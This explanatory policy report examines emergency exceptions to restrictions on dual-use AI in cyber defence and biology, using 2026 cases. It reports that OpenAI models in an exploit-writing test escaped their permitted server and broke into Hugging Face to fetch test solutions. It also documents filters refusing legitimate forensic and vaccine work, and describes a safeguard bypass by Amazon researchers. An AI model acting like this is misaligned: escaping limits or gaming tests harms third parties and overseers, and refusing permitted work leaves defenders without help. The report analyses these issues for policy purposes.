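# Pre-authorised emergency exceptions to restrictions on dual-use AI capabilities

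## What an emergency exception is, and what it is an exception to

After attacks on US water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, along with technical help and access to Daybreak, its programme for vetted cyber defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the offer but mentions no earlier agreement about who would receive which tools, or for how long.

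An emergency exception is a permission, written before a crisis, that lifts a stated restriction for stated users once a stated trigger occurs, and then lapses. A restriction here means any measure that keeps some users from using a capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most of the capabilities at issue are in hacking and biology, and they are dual-use, meaning they help with both protective and harmful work.

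Software flaws show how close the two kinds of work can be. Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics startup and a security hobbyist, used an OpenAI model to examine code used in the Ubuntu operating system and within two hours found a flaw that could let hackers take over servers, as Fernholz recounts in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it, but an attacker could have made the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to patch them or to exploit them. A user's professional standing does not establish that the work is safe either. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have led to biological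 weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Five layers of restriction

Developers and governments used five layers of restriction in 2026. An exception has to specify which layer it lifts, because different parties have the power to lift different layers.

The innermost layer is the model's training to refuse certain requests. Loosening these refusals generally takes more training, which nobody can do on the day of an attack. A model that refuses less therefore has to exist beforehand, and only the developer can make one.

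Filters are programs separate from the model, often called classifiers, that screen requests and answers. The developer runs them and can relax them for a single account. A filter can also redirect a question to another model instead of ending the conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its safeguards sent some high-risk questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

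How much each of these two layers blocks differs between developers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how the company's models handled a set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains (sequences of flaws that together open up a system) and bypassing logins. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For requests like these, an exception that only switched off the filters would have made almost no difference. The requests came from the aggressive end of security work, though, and OpenAI maintains that access without filters does help with everyday defence such as investigating an intrusion. The specialised model also scored below the general one on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well.

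*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each, changing only the filter settings. Under the public settings, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the settings for the lowest vetted tier, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and four succeeded. One tier higher, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. The filters were the obstacle in these tests, and Anthropic could lift them account by account. Anyone drafting an exception should therefore ask the developer which layer stops the work in question.

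The third layer is the trusted access programme, a developer's scheme for giving vetted users a less restricted model. The developer decides who gets access, sometimes together with a government.

Developers withhold some models from the general public. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The developer controls this layer too, but lifting it takes more than a change of settings because the safeguards for wider use may not exist yet.

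Government orders are the outermost layer of restriction. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, this removed public access, while the Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request; the administration cleared a broad launch in July. A developer cannot waive a government order, so an exception it writes alone has no effect on one.

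All five layers apply to models that a developer runs on servers it controls or supervises. They do little to restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Fernholz reports complaints from security professionals that attackers use such models with the safeguards removed while defenders wait for permission.

### The trusted access programmes

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. The pilot required identity checks for riskier work and offered more permissive models by invitation only. In April OpenAI named the first participants, including Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By August vetted access was called Daybreak and had two tiers. Daybreak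 Blue gives defenders the general models without the usual cyber filters. Daybreak Red adds the specially trained models, which since November have included the one presented in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

Anthropic ran two schemes side by side for six months. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations, and later roughly 200, access to Mythos, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The Cyber Verification Program relaxed the filters on weaker models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced their merger on 6 October into one programme with three tiers, all including Mythos models. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's. Anthropic's target times come from its current applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

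| Tier | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals doing defensive security work | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences; up to 75 users | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or flight software; up to 25 users | None set |
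| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Those whose authorised work includes exploit development or simulated attack | None stated |

Vetting gets stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity and asks for a description of the security work and an assurance about basic account security. For Red Team Access, it adds background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of competence, such as certified testers or a redacted test report. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. OpenAI lists identity verification, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations among its controls, and since September it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. In practice, vetting for OpenAI's lower tier can be light.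 Justicz told Fernholz that a photo of a driver's licence was enough to join Daybreak Blue, and also complained that OpenAI had since made the tier less useful for finding flaws.

Two days is quick for a vetting procedure but slow when an intrusion is in progress, and approval is only part of the wait. Customers who use Claude through an outside cloud provider get Mythos about five business days after approval, and on most business products an administrator must then assign the access to a team. A security firm that wants to use its access on a client's systems needs a further approval, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week. This matters because many victims call in outside responders. On Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that outgrows the user limit of an upper tier loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

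Some likely responders may be refused access. An October version of the same guide, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists reasons for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules are sensible in ordinary times, but in a national incident they could exclude contractors that a government relies on.

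Neither Anthropic's list of review times nor OpenAI's *Daybreak* page includes a faster track for applicants under attack. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's practice of granting applicants a lower tier they qualify for while it reviews their application for a higher one.

Biology has no equivalent set of published tiers. OpenAI restricts its biology model, GPT-Rosalind. Filters also enforce some of the restrictions in biology, as they do in cybersecurity; Anthropic, for example, reroutes high-risk biology questions. A public health laboratory blocked in this way during an outbreak cannot rely on the cyber programmes, because their entry requirements and permitted uses concern computer security.

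Staff of the cable company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, object to the whole arrangement because private firms alone decide who gets advanced access. They want public rules on who is eligible, what participants owe in return, in what order access widens, who coordinates, and who defines the terms. Comcast runs infrastructure and stands to gain from wider access, but the complaint has merit. Axios reported that by June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos. Still, the proposed rules cover ordinary times, and would need an addition for cases where an excluded organisation needs access the same day.

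### Executive Order 14409

US policy on early access rests mainly on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it well before the public does. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the security of critical infrastructure as one aim. Another clause rules out interpreting the framework as a mandatory licence.

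Another part of the order is closer to what a defender needs in an emergency. It instructs the Secretary of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The instruction has no trigger and no special procedure for incidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, which leaves the funding of these wider services unclear.

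Officials finished the framework by the start of August and have not published it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported at the time that the White House had no plans to publish it, and that the text expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release. In mid-October, Conner still could not tell from public documents which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the text, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal basis. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). No outsider can check whether those seven pages contain a provision for emergencies.

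The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, argues that the scheme is de facto licensing rather than voluntary, and points to the export controls imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order. It gives the hypothetical example of a White House that names one political party's committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. It grants, however, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Congressional Research Service has nearly the opposite concern, that developers may decline to take part and the review would then miss their models. For someone planning an exception, the more immediate obstacle is that the criteria are secret, so an organisation such as a water utility cannot prepare to meet them.

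### What an emergency exception is not

The trusted access programmes provide only standing access, which vetted users have whether or not there is an emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the company's arrangements with NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and Ukraine's digital ministry. These are also standing access, although Ukraine's defenders work under constant attack. Standing access is better for anyone whose need is foreseeable. An emergency exception is for users who don't have standing access, or who need more than their tier allows.

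An ad hoc waiver is a permission that the parties negotiate after a crisis has begun, as with the offer to the water utilities. By OpenAI's own account, the offer worked, since teams used the support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. But it depended on one company's goodwill and attention that week, and a utility could not have written it into an emergency plan.

If permission doesn't come in time, people improvise a bypass by switching to an unrestricted tool, often an open-weight model, or by finding a way around the restriction. The work may get done, but nobody has agreed on its limits and there may be no record of it.

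Emergency powers over AI usually let a government stop or restrict a system quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June and as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, judging by its name, would allow. An emergency exception instead permits a use that is normally restricted. The urgent procedures in the EU's AI Act do this by letting certain authorities use a high-risk system before its approval. If a government suspends a model while a hospital is using it under an exception, the two instructions conflict, and which one prevails should be settled beforehand.

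### The parts every exception needs

The closest everyday relative of an emergency exception is break-glass access in computing, a permission that lets a user override an access limit in an emergency, at the price of a log entry and questions afterwards. A hospital can build that into its own records system. An exception for AI involves a developer, an outside user and perhaps a government, so more of it has to be in writing. It needs:

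- a trigger, the event or finding that allows someone to activate the exception;
- a decider, the person or body that makes the activation, meaning the decision that the trigger has occurred and the exception is now in force;
- a scope, which states the capability, the users and the permitted tasks;
- supervision while the exception is in force;
- an expiry, the point at which the exception ends unless someone renews it;
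- an after-action review, an examination of whether the activation was justified and how people used it.

An emergency exception without a trigger is standing access. If it doesn't name who decides, the parties have to negotiate a waiver during the crisis. If it has no expiry, the temporary release becomes the default. Supervision has to cover the model as well as the user. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment (the model pursuing something its operators did not intend) as well as from misuse. The same post refers to an incident in which other models had exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

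### The open letter of August 2026

The nearest thing to a public call for emergency access was an open letter on cyber defence in late August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reported that the signatories wanted AI developers to give defenders "their most capable response models during major cyber incidents". That would be the core of an emergency exception, as it outlines a trigger (major cyber incidents) and a scope (defenders' access to the most capable response models).

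The letter as posted does not go that far. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the passage on AI developers calls for "responsible model access", funding, training and hands-on support, but does not mention incidents. Incident response appears only in the passage on governments, which urges them to coordinate it. The same passage urges them to expand trusted access programmes faster, which is a request for more standing access. Axios may have seen an earlier version or paraphrased loosely, but the posted wording is the safer guide to what the companies signed. Axios adds that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

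No developer or government appears to have announced an emergency scheme since. A week after the letter, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and support, and Anthropic followed in October with its three tiers, but both measures widen standing access. On 3 December, US officials met six companies that had signed the administration's separate AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists milestones for board reviews, external auditors and internal controls on what models may access, but none for releasing restricted capabilities in a crisis.

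## What happened in recent crises without one

Several times in 2026, restrictions stopped defenders and researchers from doing urgent work, and they had to wait, negotiate or use another tool. How strongly these episodes support an emergency exception depends on which restriction stopped the work and how much harm the delay caused, and evidence about the harm is limited.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

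In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The intruder collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the campaign to an autonomous AI agent that took tens of thousands of actions. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the case, says in an article for the training institute SANS that the intrusion lasted about four days.

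The responders wanted to use AI to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. By Hugging Face's account, the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company did not name the providers. It wrote of several models, while *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a single unnamed American one. It is also unclear which layer of restriction blocked the requests. Hugging Face blames the providers' "guardrails", which suggests filters, but Lee writes that the models themselves refused.

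As an improvised workaround, the responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face, this took hours instead of the usual days.

The harm done by the refusals is hard to establish. Hugging Face does not report how long its staff spent on the hosted models before giving up, or whether the intruder gained anything in that time. The company had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, but Lee attributes this to test code the agent had scattered, which responders could not tell apart from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). The documented harm is therefore an interruption of unknown length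 in an analysis that still finished quickly.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack on Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to write working exploits for known flaws. The models were supposed to reach only an internal server for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke in to fetch them.

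On the way, the models used a third party's code-running environment as a staging point, according to Hugging Face's later technical report, as described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The technology chief of Modal, which hosted the environment, told Axios that a customer had left it open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

Before it knew who was responsible for the attack, Hugging Face wrote that no usage policy bound the attacker, while safeguards blocked its own forensic work. OpenAI later confirmed part of this complaint, saying that it had switched safeguards off for the attacking models. Nobody has said whether OpenAI's models were among those whose safeguards blocked the forensic work. By the time OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with open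 models.

Hugging Face said that it was passing its experience on to the providers, and that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to vet a capable model in advance and have it ready to run on their own machines. This avoids a lockout and keeps attack data and stolen credentials inside the victim's network. An emergency exception for a hosted model would deal with the lockout, but the victim would still have to send its log to an outside company.

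Others drew bolder conclusions. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the victim's account. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that American developers should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Simon Willison, a software developer who set out the public record of the incident (Willison 2026), considered it the strongest case yet that uneven access to models harms security.

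Lee makes the objection most directly relevant to emergency exceptions: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee admits to an author's bias towards the post-mortem, which recommends the same preparation. The advice suits a company with its own servers and AI staff. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller victim without such hardware could do anything comparable, and another replied that a few compact machines would be enough. Neither cited a test of this. A school district or small clinic would probably have neither the machines nor anyone to run them, so a hosted model may be the only one available to them.

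### Hantavirus and Lassa fever

Press reports in 2026 said that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. This is the best-known claim about biology but also the weakest, because no public account seems to establish which requests failed, for how long, or with what consequences. Hantaviruses usually pass from rodents to people and can kill; the Andes virus is the only one known to spread between people as well. CDC issued its first advisory on the outbreak on 8 May 2026 (CDC, *2026 Hantavirus Outbreak*, 2026) and wrapped up its response in the week of 24 June (CDC, *Transcript*, 2026).

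Around March, the Department of Health and Human Services, to which the CDC belongs, told its employees to stop using Claude as President Trump sought to blacklist Anthropic across the government. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* adds that ChatGPT Enterprise and Google Gemini remained available to staff. If the ban still held in May, the CDC's researchers had no official access to Claude, so removing every biology filter would not have helped them.

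There is better evidence that Claude's filters stopped harmless questions about the virus. In May a forum user asked Claude Opus 4.7 how to develop a hantavirus vaccine, and the filters paused the chat. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, by pell, reproduces the notice, which acknowledged that the filters occasionally stop normal, safe conversations and offered to continue with an older model, Sonnet 4. The question was general and had no deadline, so the case suggests that the filter reacted to the subject but is little evidence of how it would have treated an outbreak laboratory's requests.

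A researcher working on Lassa fever, a viral disease that recurs in West Africa, has described a more serious obstacle. After a resurgence in Nigeria, the federal government called on scientists to develop vaccines. The researcher's laboratory builds vaccines on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The laboratory planned to compare the genomes of circulating Lassa strains, choose representative ones, and design epitopes, the fragments of a virus that the immune system recognises. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of this work as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese system, helped much more, and the researcher used it to design epitopes that are now ready to be mounted on phages and tested.

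The account gives no dates and reports no lost time. Only laboratory work can show whether the designs are any good. The researcher supports biological safeguards but asks what a refusal achieves when another supplier's model will answer the same request. The question is fair, but DeepSeek's usefulness on one legitimate project does not show that it could match the strongest models on the dangerous work the safeguards are meant to prevent.

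Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not get elsewhere. A narrower filter would have taken weeks or months to build, and Anthropic preferred to release the model for other subjects in the meantime. Fable 5 came out a month after the first hantavirus advisory, so its filters could not have affected researchers in May.

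On 7 August Anthropic retrained the filter, and in its tests the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped clinicians and people with health and education questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where an outbreak team does most of its work, still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* has since announced an access programme for biology.

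### How often safeguards refuse legitimate biology

BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark from the bioinformatics company LatchBio and its partners at American Wetware, provides some figures on how common such refusals are, which single complaints cannot show. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 107 tasks written by 14 specialists in fields such as virology, immunology and synthetic biology. Sixty-one are routine tasks that the specialists adapted from published analyses. The other 46 are red-team tasks, fictional projects that look like real research but conceal a biological hazard. An ideal system would carry out every routine task and refuse every red-team task.

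The team tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model work as an agent. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of routine, legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. This gap widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3. Biosafety levels rate how strictly a laboratory must contain what it handles. The highest, level 4, covers Lassa virus but had too few tasks to support a conclusion, so the benchmark is least informative about the pathogens whose outbreaks cause the most alarm.

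In most configurations, the provider's filters caused more of the refusals than the model did. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, filters stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%. LatchBio believes that the filters respond to surface wording. Routine tasks tend to contain words such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion", whereas the specialists wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious alarm words. LatchBio also notes that configurations that refused more routine work refused more hazards too, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). But the correlation would be about as high if some developers were stricter than others. The higher refusal rate on legitimate work is stronger evidence for LatchBio's explanation.

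The team also asked the agents to judge whether a task should go ahead rather than do it. In one such configuration, GPT-5.5 refused 60% of routine tasks, and two thirds of those refusals happened because a filter intervened before the model could decide. When judging, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly turned down between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to perform them, so they still missed most of the hazards. LatchBio calls this result preliminary because the filters left few decisions for the models to make.

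The most useful finding for anyone drafting an exception is how the refusals divide between the filters and the model. With the filters off, a vetted laboratory using GPT-5.5 could avoid most of the refusals without needing a specially trained model. The actual reduction might be smaller, because the model would then see tasks that the filters had blocked and could decline some of them.

The benchmark is limited evidence of an emergency need. None of its published results concern an outbreak, measure the hours lost to a refusal, or show how vetted accounts fare. American Wetware also has a stake in the matter, since one of its members, Patrick Boyle, describes daily frustration with using frontier AI for bioengineering.

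### The export-control order of June 2026

In the third case, the government imposed the restriction. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

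Although the order did not forbid Americans to use the models, Anthropic shut them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. As a result, American defenders who could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 lost access to it. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

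The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify a recall. In its tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

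Security specialists protested within days. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a veteran of programmes for reporting software flaws, wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Other experts feared that developers would expect punishment for models that can find flaws, and so would remove abilities that defenders already relied on. Researchers also warned that the government was giving adversaries an advantage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a milder reaction from Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official now at FTI Consulting, who expected "some frustration that we seem to have slowed this down".

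These protests were about lost opportunity and bad precedent. None of the protesters identified an attack that succeeded because Mythos 5 was offline. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models or competitors' models, though these were less helpful. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so defenders did lose something, although nobody has measured how much.

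On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). This ad hoc waiver had taken two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that officials had spent those two weeks working with the company (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost three weeks after the order. At the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

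Anthropic and the government had to settle everything during the suspension. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and several agency heads approved the changes one after another, according to Axios. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in return for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks in its models, agree procedures for future releases with the government, and report malicious activity (9to5Mac quotes the letter). Part of the burden fell on defenders, because the new filter flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

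Anthropic blamed the lack of a common standard for judging how serious a bypass of safeguards is. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores a bypass on four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have kept the June finding from causing a recall. As described, it guides the response to a safeguard weakness but makes no provision for defenders who lose access as a result.

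### Which cases needed an emergency release

Better filters would have solved the simplest problems. Nobody should need an emergency procedure to ask in general terms how a vaccine might be developed, and Anthropic's August update showed that retraining can remove most such false alarms. The company later made a similar correction in cybersecurity, where the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false alarms than before, partly because Anthropic decided to let users search for software flaws but not write exploits for them.

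Retraining will not help with work that a developer blocks deliberately. Anthropic diverts virology requests because the same answers could serve a weapons programme, and a more accurate filter would still divert them. A virologist therefore needs permission that depends on who is asking. Standing access would have been enough for the Lassa project. Vaccine design takes months or years, so a few weeks of review would have done little damage, provided that a Nigerian laboratory could apply and had a fair chance of passing. Standing access would also have been enough for the CDC, which can foresee that it will need help with dangerous viruses every year. A provincial hospital that happens to receive the first patients has a better claim to an emergency exception, but none of the reported cases involves such a hospital.

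Hugging Face came closer to a true emergency, but much of its difficulty arose because it lacked standing access, for which it was an obvious candidate. A filter that could recognise the log of a past attack might also have let it through. Those remedies leave out victims who have never applied to any programme. Anthropic now aims to complete its fastest published review in two days, whereas Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. The case shows that an urgent need can arise without warning and that existing procedures would be too slow to meet it. The responders had a good substitute and the skill to use it, so the case is not evidence that serious harm follows when such a need goes unmet.

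Neither better filters nor quicker vetting could have helped with the June order. The Glasswing partners had already passed vetting and still lost Mythos 5. Only an exemption in the order would have kept them working, and officials conceded a version of one after two weeks. To take effect on the first evening, the exemption would have required a list of critical organisations and a way to establish the nationality of the people using the model at each one. The government would have had to write it before 12 June, because Anthropic could not have granted it alone.

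## Choosing between an emergency exception and the alternatives

An organisation that may need a restricted capability in a crisis has three alternatives to an emergency exception. It can apply for standing access now, keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines, or ask for an ad hoc waiver once the crisis has begun. Defenders relied on all three in 2026. Nobody appears to have activated a pre-authorised exception for AI, so the last row of the table describes a design target.

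| Option | Speed in a crisis | Who has the capability | Outside oversight | Cost in ordinary times | Dependence on one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider standing access | Immediate for members, days or weeks for others | Every member, all year | The developer's vetting and monitoring | Vetting and monitoring every member | High |
| Open-weight model kept ready | Immediate, if machines and staff are in place | Anyone who downloads it | None | Hardware, testing, updates | Low |
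| Ad hoc waiver | Unpredictable; two weeks in June 2026 | The few who negotiate one | Whatever the parties think to include | Almost none | High |
| Pre-authorised exception | Hours | Stated users, for a stated period | Agreed beforehand | Drafting, rehearsal, staff on call | High, unless two developers sign |

Standing access is best for users with a foreseeable need and work that a developer can allow all year round. An open-weight model suits an organisation with skilled staff, sensitive data and tasks that a somewhat weaker model can do. A waiver makes sense for events so unusual that nobody could have drafted terms for them in advance. An emergency exception is therefore useful in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the work is urgent, open models do it poorly, and either the users are outside every access programme or the capabilities are too dangerous to leave switched on.

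Three of the four options fail if the developer withdraws its model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when Anthropic shut off its models in June. An exception signed with Anthropic alone would have failed too. The paper advises states to negotiate guarantees of access and to hold open-weight models as a hedge. A hospital network or a utility could apply this advice by signing with two developers or naming an open-weight fallback in its plan.

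### The limits of improvisation

A waiver requires almost nothing until someone needs it, and its terms can fit the facts exactly, but it is slow to arrange. Chatham House, a London think tank, expects that improvising completely in an AI crisis would take too long, and wants governments to keep agreements drafted and ready. Its example is an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (greenhouse gases used in cooling) to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The text existed years before countries were willing to adopt it at Kigali in 2016, and once they were willing, they agreed relatively quickly.

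The example shows that having a text ready saves time once people want to act. It is weak evidence about releases within hours, because even fast diplomacy takes months. The contingency powers that Chatham House recommends would also mostly let governments demand data and restrict systems, rather than release anything. Still, drafting terms in advance would save time in an emergency release too. Two parties who begin negotiating during an intrusion must agree on users, tasks, logging and liability while the damage continues, and they could have settled nearly all of this beforehand.

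Waivers also favour the well connected. A large bank can reach a developer's executives on a Sunday, and a rural water company probably cannot.

### A model on one's own machines

DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* describes practical advantages of local models beyond the privacy and freedom from refusals that Hugging Face valued. No provider limits how many requests an investigator sends, and large volumes of logs may cost less to process. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models and so has a stake in the subject, but still acknowledges that commercial frontier models are usually the best available and that many workflows can switch between the two as the task requires.

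Unlike hosted access, a local copy also cannot be withdrawn. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as a danger, since nobody can recall or contain a model once its developer has published the weights. But it helps the defender, because no company or ministry can switch the copy off in the middle of an incident, though a government could still forbid its use. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on such models carries more political risk than people commonly assume.

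A defender who runs an open-weight model takes on work that a hosted provider would otherwise do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one family met all four standards it proposes, and most met none. A hospital that downloads a model therefore cannot assume that anyone has tested it adequately. Training the model on new data can also weaken its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this by accident, and standard tests often missed the change.

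Nobody outside the organisation sees what its staff do with a local model. This matters little when they are sorting their own network's logs, as Hugging Face's responders did, but if they are writing a working exploit or redesigning part of a virus, a mistake or a dishonest employee could harm people elsewhere.

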